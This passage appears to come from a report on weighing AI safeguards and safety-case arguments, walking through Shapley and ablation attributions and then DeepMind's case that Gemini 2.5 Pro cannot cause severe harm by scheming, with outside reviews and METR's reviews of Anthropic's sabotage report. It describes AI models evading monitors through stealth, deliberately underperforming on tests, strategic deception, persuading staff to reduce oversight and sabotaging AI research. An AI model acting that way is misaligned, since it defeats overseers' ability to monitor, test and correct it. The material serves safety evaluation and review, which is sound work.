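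Engineers often calculate these measures by assuming that parts fail independently. Here, that assumption would give a failure rate of 2.5 per cent instead of 8, so the safeguards would seem to work much better together than they do.

### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley introduced a method for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes it as "the unique fair division rule in cooperative games". To apply it to safeguards, testers consider every order in which they could add the safeguards. For each order, they note how much additional harm each safeguard prevents when they add it, then average that amount over all the orders.

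| Order | Credit for filter | Credit for refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Filter first | 70 | 2 |
| Refusal training first | 12 | 60 |
| Average | 41 | 31 |

The shares add up to 72 because each safeguard gets credit for half of the 58 attempts that both would stop. The log gets no credit, wherever it comes in the order.

For *n* safeguards, the share of safeguard *i* is:

Sum over every set S that excludes *i* of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and *i*) − v(S)]

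Here v(S) is the amount of harm the safeguards in S prevent together, s is the number of safeguards in S, and the factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly those safeguards come before *i*. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same formula to divide a score among three AI agents that work on medical questions.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions, or axioms:

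- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two safeguards that make the same difference to every combination get the same share.
- **Null player:** a safeguard that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the total is the sum of two separate results, each share is the sum of the shares in those results.

With two effective safeguards, the Shapley shares equal the main effects in a factorial design, but with more they can differ. If each of three safeguards could prevent all the harm alone, each would get a Shapley share of one-third of the total. Each main effect would be only one-quarter, because adding a safeguard would change the result only when both of the others were absent, which is one of their four possible combinations.

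An exact calculation needs as many conditions as a full factorial design, although testers can estimate the shares from a random sample of orders. A more basic objection is that the shares may not correspond to any change a developer could make. No single change to the example system alters the harm rate by 41 points. The equal split of the 58 attempts also comes from a fairness rule, and no further testing could show that each safeguard actually stopped 29.

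The division can also depend on how the developer counts the safeguards. Suppose the filter consists of a detector and a blocker, each useless without the other, and the developer counts them separately. Refusal training's share then rises from 31 to about 41, while the detector and blocker together get about 31. Refusal training's share was smaller than the filter's and is now larger, although the system and its harm rates are the same.

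Each safeguard's share also depends on the scale used. The two safeguards together reduce harm from 80 to 8 per cent, a factor of ten. If testers divide the logarithm of this factor instead of the 72-point reduction, the filter's share rises from 57 to 65 per cent.

### Which figure to use

| Method | Filter | Refusal training | Log | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off one at a time | 12 | 2 | 0 | Which safeguard to remove, if any |
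| Testing each alone | 70 | 60 | 0 | Which to install if only one is affordable |
| Birnbaum importance | 20 | 10 | 0 | Which to improve, if equal improvements cost the same |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 100% | 100% | 0% | Which failures to investigate in the remaining harm |
| Shapley value or main effect | 41 | 31 | 0 | How to share credit or a budget by an agreed rule |

The methods give different results because they measure different things. A developer who wants to save money by dropping refusal training needs to know how much protection would be lost by removing it (2 points), and would be badly misled by how much it provides alone (60 points). Someone who has to launch quickly with a single safeguard needs to know how much each one provides alone (70 and 60 points). A safety case containing only the claim that refusal training "accounts for 31 points of the reduction" doesn't help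 with either decision.

Very different systems can have the same Shapley values. Suppose another assistant has harm rates of 80 per cent with no safeguards, 39 per cent with the filter, 49 per cent with refusal training and 8 per cent with both. The shares are again 41 points for the filter and 31 for refusal training. But removing refusal training from this assistant would raise harm from 8 to 39 per cent, whereas in the original example it would rise only to 10. A safety case should therefore include the rate for every combination tested, from which readers can calculate the shares themselves.

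### Sensitivity analysis of the argument

The methods so far divide an outcome among safeguards, but sensitivity analysis can start from the claims that make up the argument. An analyst gives each claim a probability and calculates the probability of the top claim, often with a Bayesian network. Next, the analyst sets one claim's probability to 0 and then to 1, leaves the others alone, and records how much the top claim's probability changes between the two settings. This difference has the same form as Birnbaum importance.

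Suppose that in a safety case, the claim that the filter performs in use as it did in the tests has a probability of 0.9, and the same claim about refusal training has a probability of 0.6. Suppose also that the two claims are independent, and that a safeguard has no effect if the claim about it is false. The results depend on how much harm the top claim allows.

| Harm allowed by the top claim | Probability of the top claim | Swing from filter claim | Swing from refusal-training claim |
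|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Up to 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Up to 9% | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Either safeguard is enough to keep harm below 25 per cent. The filter alone can keep it to 10 per cent, so at that limit the argument doesn't need the claim about refusal training. A limit of 9 per cent requires both safeguards, and the claim about refusal training has the larger swing because the claim about the filter is more probable. The safeguards and the test results are the same in every row, so a safeguard's share of the harm prevented doesn't measure how much the argument depends on the claim about it.

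Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, use a tornado graph, a bar chart with the longest bar at the top, to show how much confidence in a claim changes as confidence in each line of support varies. In their example, two lines of support give a claim a confidence of about 0.86. Varying confidence in the stronger line from 0 to 1 moves this figure between 0.49 and 0.95. By their formula, doing the same for the weaker line moves it only between 0.72 and 0.92. They note that the method doesn't show what happens when several claims change together or which claim would be easiest to strengthen.

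*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes ranking doubts by how much they affect confidence in the top claim, whether they would break the logic of the argument, how likely they are to be justified, and how much work they would take to resolve.

Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna address part of the first problem in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (2025). They became interested in it when engineers discovered, after a safety case had been issued, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. The fault cast doubt on evidence throughout the argument, but the chart could not show the connection. Hobbs and colleagues therefore label each piece of evidence with details such as who approved it and which equipment the engineers used.

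One study tested a program that looks for doubts shared by several parts of a safety case. The test used a realistic but artificial case for a train control system, with 105 claims, strategies and pieces of evidence. The program detected that someone had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it, then found that the same person had approved almost all the verification reports. Doubting all of that person's approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 68 per cent. An analysis that varied one claim at a time would have missed how much the top claim depended on this person.

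A swing shows how much certainty about a claim would matter, but not how much support a test has already provided. An analyst can divide that support by applying the Shapley value to the probability of the top claim. Suppose both claims in the example had a probability of 0.5 before testing.

| Harm allowed by the top claim | Rise in its probability | Due to evidence about the filter | Due to evidence about refusal training |
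|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 0.75 to 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Up to 10% | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Up to 9% | 0.25 to 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

This comes closer than the split of 41 and 31 to dividing a result among an argument's components, but it depends on the analyst's prior probabilities and still measures support for the top claim. The evidence raises the probability of the claim about refusal training from 0.5 to 0.6 in every row, even where that claim's share of the support for the top claim is zero.

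### What a zero means

Every method gives the log zero credit. The testers counted harmful answers, but staff read the log only after the assistant has answered, so the log could not affect the count. Under the null-player axiom, a safeguard that made no difference gets zero credit, whatever the reason.

The safety case might claim that staff can use the log to trace misuse within a day. The harm rates in the example are not evidence for or against this claim. To test it, the developer could stage some misuse and time how long staff take to trace it.

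A safeguard may also score zero because of the kind of attempts in the test. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried three kinds of harmful prompt on each safeguard that could block them. One filter blocked every prompt of one kind and none of the other two, so testers who used only one kind might have thought the filter was perfect or useless, depending on which kind they chose. Another safeguard blocked none of the prompts. That is a better reason to doubt it, although Alotaibi and Ahmed had set it to block only about 1 per cent of ordinary requests, and a stricter setting might have blocked more harmful prompts.

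A strong safeguard can reduce a weaker one's ablation score to zero. If the filter in the invented example stopped every harmful attempt, removing refusal training would make no difference, even though refusal training would prevent 60 points of harm on its own. Chance can also produce a zero, because with 50 attempts in each condition, the 2-point contribution of refusal training amounts to a single attempt.

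A zero is good evidence that a safeguard is useless only if a working safeguard would probably have changed the result of the same test. Reports should therefore distinguish "tested, no effect found" from "not tested here". The log belongs in the second group, so it would be a mistake to remove it because of its zero.

### Scoring each claim separately

Reviewers can also assess the parts of a safety case without dividing a result among them. Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing a Safety Case*, propose such a method for automated driving. They score each claim on procedural support, which is whether the developer has properly specified a process, and implementation support, which is whether the developer can show that people have applied it. They assess the status of the evidence separately.

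The table shows how a reviewer might apply these three headings to the AI assistant. The entries are invented and do not follow Schnelle and colleagues' scoring tables.

| Claim | Procedural support | Implementation support | Evidence status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter performs as it did in the tests | Strong | Strong | Complete and current |
| Refusal training performs as it did in the tests | Strong | Partial, since staff skipped some planned checks | Report covers an earlier model |
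| Staff can trace misuse within a day | Strong | None, since nobody has tried it | No report yet |

The log now seems to have some value. The developer has a written procedure for using it but hasn't shown that the procedure works, so the next step is a trial. The entries for refusal training suggest two tasks, completing the checks and testing the current model, which a single figure such as 31 points would not show.

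With separate scores, a developer also doesn't have to divide credit for the 58 attempts that either safeguard would stop, but the scores don't reflect this overlap. The filter and refusal training could both get full marks while 8 per cent of attempts still ended in harm. A developer can specify a process well and follow it carefully without getting a safe result, so high scores for procedure and implementation can't replace a measurement of harm.

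Schnelle and colleagues intend their scores mainly for a company's own decisions about what to improve, and say that the method is not conclusive on its own. The scores show which claims about the safeguards still need work. The method seems most useful alongside the harm rates for each combination of safeguards, which show what the safeguards achieve together.

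## Published AI safety arguments examined claim by claim

Few AI developers publish a safety argument in enough detail for outsiders to match each piece of evidence with a particular claim. In one of the clearest public examples, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues argue that Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing objectives that the model's developers did not intend.

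### The claims in DeepMind's safety case

Phuong and colleagues do not try to show that the model's goals are good, which would be much harder. They argue that it lacks the ability to cause severe harm even if it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with its developers' intentions. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two premises:

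1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks top human-level stealth or lacks basic situational awareness.

Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is its ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it is working in.

The conclusion depends on both premises. Premise 2 holds if either of its two parts holds. Each part requires that the tests suit the ability and that the model does badly on them. The argument therefore has six main claims.

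| Claim | Evidence that DeepMind cites |
|---|---|
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | "Threat modelling and examples" concerning oversight of humans |
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | "Expert consensus" |
| The stealth tests reflect the ability that real scheming requires | The design of five tests |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Scores for the model and for humans |
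| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | The design of eleven tests |
| The model fails the awareness tests | The model's scores |

Test scores bear directly on only the two claims about how well the model performed. The other four depend on published literature, reasoning about oversight and the design of the tests.

How reassuring the stealth scores are also depends on premise 1. A model scoring worse than humans is reassuring only if oversight would stop a human from causing severe harm and the model will face oversight at least as strong. If ordinary employees could already cause severe harm, a model could be less stealthy than they are and still be dangerous. Measuring the model's stealth more precisely would not resolve this doubt.

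Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on both sets of tests, and Phuong and colleagues concluded that a model with such results is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. They limited this conclusion to the model and its immediate successors over about four months, so it does not cover models from 2026.

### How outside reviewers graded the evidence

Barrett and colleagues published their review in April 2026. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0.

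Two team members graded the test evidence at three levels: whether the tests fit the ability, whether the model's performance on them was robustly poor, and whether the results carry over to deployment. At each level they asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, as a likelihood ratio does. The possible grades were strong, moderate or weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

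| What the claim concerns | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests fit the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

DeepMind's argument needs at least one of the claims in the bottom row. The reviewers found moderate support only for narrower claims, such as the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show stealth at the level of top humans on the tasks DeepMind designed.

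The grades measure support, not probability, so multiplying them does not give a level of confidence in the top claim. The reviewers did not publish numbers because the likelihoods would have been highly subjective and the evidence overlaps. They also thought the main disputes were about whether the tests measure the right thing and whether the results carry over to deployment.

For the claim that the model fails the awareness tests, the reviewers say only that one would expect widespread failure if the claim were true. They don't say how likely that result would be if the claim were false. Their written reasons are more convincing for the claims about deployment, where they name rival explanations.

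### Why two stealth tests carried most of the weight

Barrett and colleagues relied mainly on two of the five stealth tests. One measures whether a model can carry out a hidden task from start to finish and cover its tracks, and the other whether it can avoid detection by an active monitor. A model with top human-level stealth should have done much better on both than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

Another test measures whether a model can break rules strategically over a long task without getting caught. A model that is good at hiding its actions could still fail because it is bad at planning, exploring or managing risk. The remaining two tests involve a pattern of oversight and influence over human decisions. The reviewers thought these results could easily reflect persuasiveness, speed, weak oversight or users who were short of time.

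As an invented example, suppose a model without top human-level stealth fails 95 per cent of the time on each of two tests, one of covering its tracks and one involving a long task. If a model with that ability fails the first test only 20 per cent of the time, a failure on it has a likelihood ratio of almost 5 in favour of the model lacking the ability. If poor planning makes a model with the ability fail the long task 70 per cent of the time, a failure on that task has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

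The reviewers are not quite consistent about the tests of oversight patterns and influence. They call them weak evidence that the model lacks stealth in one appendix, and weak evidence that it has stealth in another. In the influence test, models swayed human decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected. This result counts against DeepMind's claim about stealth if success required stealth, but hardly bears on that claim if success mainly required persuasion. Even then, it could count against the top claim, because misleading people into bad decisions is one of the routes to severe harm that DeepMind considers.

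DeepMind could similarly argue that a model that fails a test because it plans badly may be safe for that reason, since severe harm through scheming presumably requires good planning as well as stealth. The failure would then support the top claim but not the component about stealth, and the safety case would need a separate component about planning.

A difficulty the reviewers raise about the whole set of tests would also apply to such a component. The tests mainly examined the model on its own, but tools, memory and other software around a model might make up for its weaknesses. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a deployed system with eleven parts, including the people who oversee it, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model.

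### Why eleven awareness tests counted as about three

Nine of the eleven awareness tests measure much the same thing, which is whether a model notices that it cannot complete a task unless it changes a settings file. The other two each measure a different ability, so Barrett and colleagues counted about three distinct tests.

If a failure on each test had a likelihood ratio of 2, eleven independent failures would have a combined ratio of 2,048, and three would have a combined ratio of 8.

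The tests also do not directly cover everything in DeepMind's own account of situational awareness. According to the reviewers, that account includes knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to achieve something, and seeking new information. And because the tests mostly take place in a single session, they miss any awareness a model might build up over several sessions.

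A model can fail these tests for reasons other than a lack of understanding, because the tests record only what it does. It might realise that it could change its settings but lack the persistence or technical skill to do so. It might also underperform deliberately. The reviewers raise this possibility against both the stealth tests and the awareness tests, so it could defeat both parts of the argument.

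### Replacing "or" with "and"

The reviewers objected to the "or" in premise 2. They argued that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm if someone included the relevant information in its instructions. They also argued that a model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to reduce oversight, or cause harm openly with their approval. Barrett and colleagues recommended a conjunctive argument, which would require DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities. The guidance they followed generally discourages disjunctive arguments because adequate confidence often needs both subclaims.

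The examples are objections to premise 1 rather than to the word "or". If severe harm required both abilities, lacking either one would prevent it, so "or" would be correct and the tests would only have to show that one ability is missing.

| What is enough for severe harm | What the tests would have to show |
|---|---|
| Only both abilities together | The model lacks at least one |
| Either ability on its own | The model lacks both |
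| Neither ability | Tests of these two abilities cannot establish safety |

Changing "or" to "and" would make the argument much harder to support. If each claim of inability were 80 per cent probable and the two were independent, there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one is true but only a 64 per cent chance that both are.

Even then, the argument would not cover harm that requires neither stealth nor situational awareness. The reviewers describe several ways such harm could happen. In one, an engineer gives an AI coding assistant too much access, and a colleague approves a change that causes a widespread outage. The two abilities might make this easier, but the reviewers do not consider either necessary.

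The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". It does not mention scheming, although DeepMind could reasonably reply that its argument is about scheming and not about accidents. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind chose its tests to measure the abilities that scheming requires, but with this wording they have to support a claim about every way a misaligned model could cause severe harm. The reviewers recommend either narrowing the top claim or adding arguments about the ways that do not involve scheming.

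### Premises that no test supports

The evidence for premise 1 is weaker than its labels suggest. DeepMind cites a 2022 report by Cotra and a 2024 paper by Ngo and colleagues as evidence of an "expert consensus" that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. According to Barrett and colleagues, Cotra's report supports the claim that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness, but does not specify how much. Ngo and colleagues discuss why situational awareness matters, but also describe alignment failures that don't require it.

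The claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm is labelled "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. They called this an intuitive analogy and found no formal threat modelling or worked examples.

They also looked for counterexamples and found two incidents that caused large losses without requiring exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

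Both accidents show that a single bad change can get through ordinary checks when nobody is trying to hide it. A deliberate change might get through in the same way, but accidents are not direct evidence of how well oversight stops people who intend harm. The Knight Capital example is weaker because its losses fall below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The reviewers set that threshold themselves because DeepMind had not defined severe harm.

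Supporting this part of the argument requires evidence about the oversight that the model will actually face. Better stealth and awareness tests could not provide that evidence, which would have to come from DeepMind's operations.

### What the review achieved

The two people who graded the evidence found the process valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they said the outputs "were not directly useful". They suggest grading evidence if time permits. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's expectation that weighing evidence helps mainly by making assessors consider the alternatives. The reasons behind a grade also seem more useful to a developer than a grade such as "weak confirmation", because learning that nine tests measure the same thing suggests which new tests to write.

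Barrett and colleagues tried to break the safety case to counter its authors' confirmation bias. They held it to the standards of a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research. A research paper could reasonably fall short of those standards. They tried to show only that the safety case had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm. They did not assess overall confidence because too many defeaters remained.

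DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters that the reviewers listed, including the possibility that its tests were too narrow and that its human baselines were few and noisy. The reviewers praised DeepMind for explaining its argument clearly and publishing the tests, and attributed the gaps to the current state of the field. But they complained that DeepMind had neither estimated the risks from the defeaters it noted nor explained why those risks were acceptable.

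DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began, and the reviewers gave it a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Their published paper does not include a response from DeepMind.

### The same tests on a later model

Google repeated the tests on a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, and published the results in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* in November 2025. The model solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Its scores were not consistently better than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google concluded that it still lacked the necessary ability in both areas.

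These results suggest that the nine similar awareness tests are not quite the same test repeated. Only two of the eleven tests are outside that group, so Gemini 3 Pro must have solved at least one of the nine and failed at least six. Together, the nine give more information than one test but less than nine independent tests.

Google also used the results to interpret a report from outside testers that Gemini 3 Pro shows "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google judged that this propensity was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. A claim that a model lacks an ability can be a good reason to worry less about its tendencies, but only if the claim is well supported. Barrett and colleagues later judged that the same kind of evidence only weakly supported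 such a claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google had better evidence for one route to harm, the sabotage of AI research. Outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro more capable of such sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but it did not consistently succeed at complex tasks with several steps. They concluded that it was unlikely to be able to cause catastrophic harm on its own by sabotaging AI research inside the company. These tests bear more directly on the danger than a general test of stealth does, but they cover only one of the routes that DeepMind considers.

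Google also looked for deliberate underperformance, partly by reading transcripts, and found no examples. This is some evidence against deliberate underperformance, which the 2025 safety case had not ruled out. But the transcripts showed that the model recognised it was in an artificial environment. While attempting an easier version of one awareness test, it reasoned that the task was "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment".

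In another awareness test, Gemini 3 Pro considered whether to repair a faulty tool and reasoned that the usual approach in environments like this one is to keep using the tool provided. If it then left the tool alone, it would have failed the test partly because it had thought about its situation. Such a failure would be poor evidence that a model lacks situational awareness.

These tests matter more now than they did in November 2025, when Google had no explicit criteria for how much risk it would accept in this area. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, defines a level of stealth and situational awareness above which the company will periodically assess the risk from misalignment. If a model reaches none of the levels in the framework, Google treats its risk as acceptable, on the grounds that the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially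 to serious harm. A low score can therefore affect whether Google assesses a model further, so it matters a great deal whether low scores carry over to deployment.

Other tests measure what Gemini models tend to do. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports misbehaviour in around 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when the auditing program was more adversarial. These results do not affect DeepMind's argument that Gemini lacks the ability to scheme, because that argument already allows for a misaligned model. They would matter to a safety case that claimed Gemini rarely tries to scheme, but a low rate would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the models typically behaved more safely when they recognised an evaluation.

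### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

In March 2026, METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the report's subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

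METR could accept the conclusion while doubting some of its components, partly because it had other evidence. The model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability, and METR said it would have been less confident without this record. Like a whole-system test, the record can support the conclusion without strengthening any of the components METR doubted.

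The lack of major incidents and the lack of new capability demonstrations are evidence about different claims. Suppose a dangerous model would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a visible major incident within a month, and a safe model would have none. A month without incidents would then favour safety by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. Covert sabotage might also go unnoticed for much longer than a month.

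If Claude Opus 4.6 had dramatic abilities that Anthropic's tests missed, there might be an 80 per cent chance that one of its many users would have demonstrated them within weeks. The absence of such demonstrations would then have a likelihood ratio of about 5 in favour of the model having no such abilities. On these invented figures, the deployment record is much better evidence that the tests did not badly underestimate the model than that the model is not engaged in sabotage.

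METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the revised report generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

METR later reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI automating research and development in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR questioned some survey evidence because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also thought the overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it completely.

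Better evidence could resolve the doubt about the survey but would not fill the gap in the argument. Even conclusive proof that a model cannot fully automate AI research would not show how much the model can speed up that research, so Anthropic would need a separate claim with its own evidence. METR adds that Anthropic's argument and METR's review apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to Anthropic's later model, Claude Mythos Preview.
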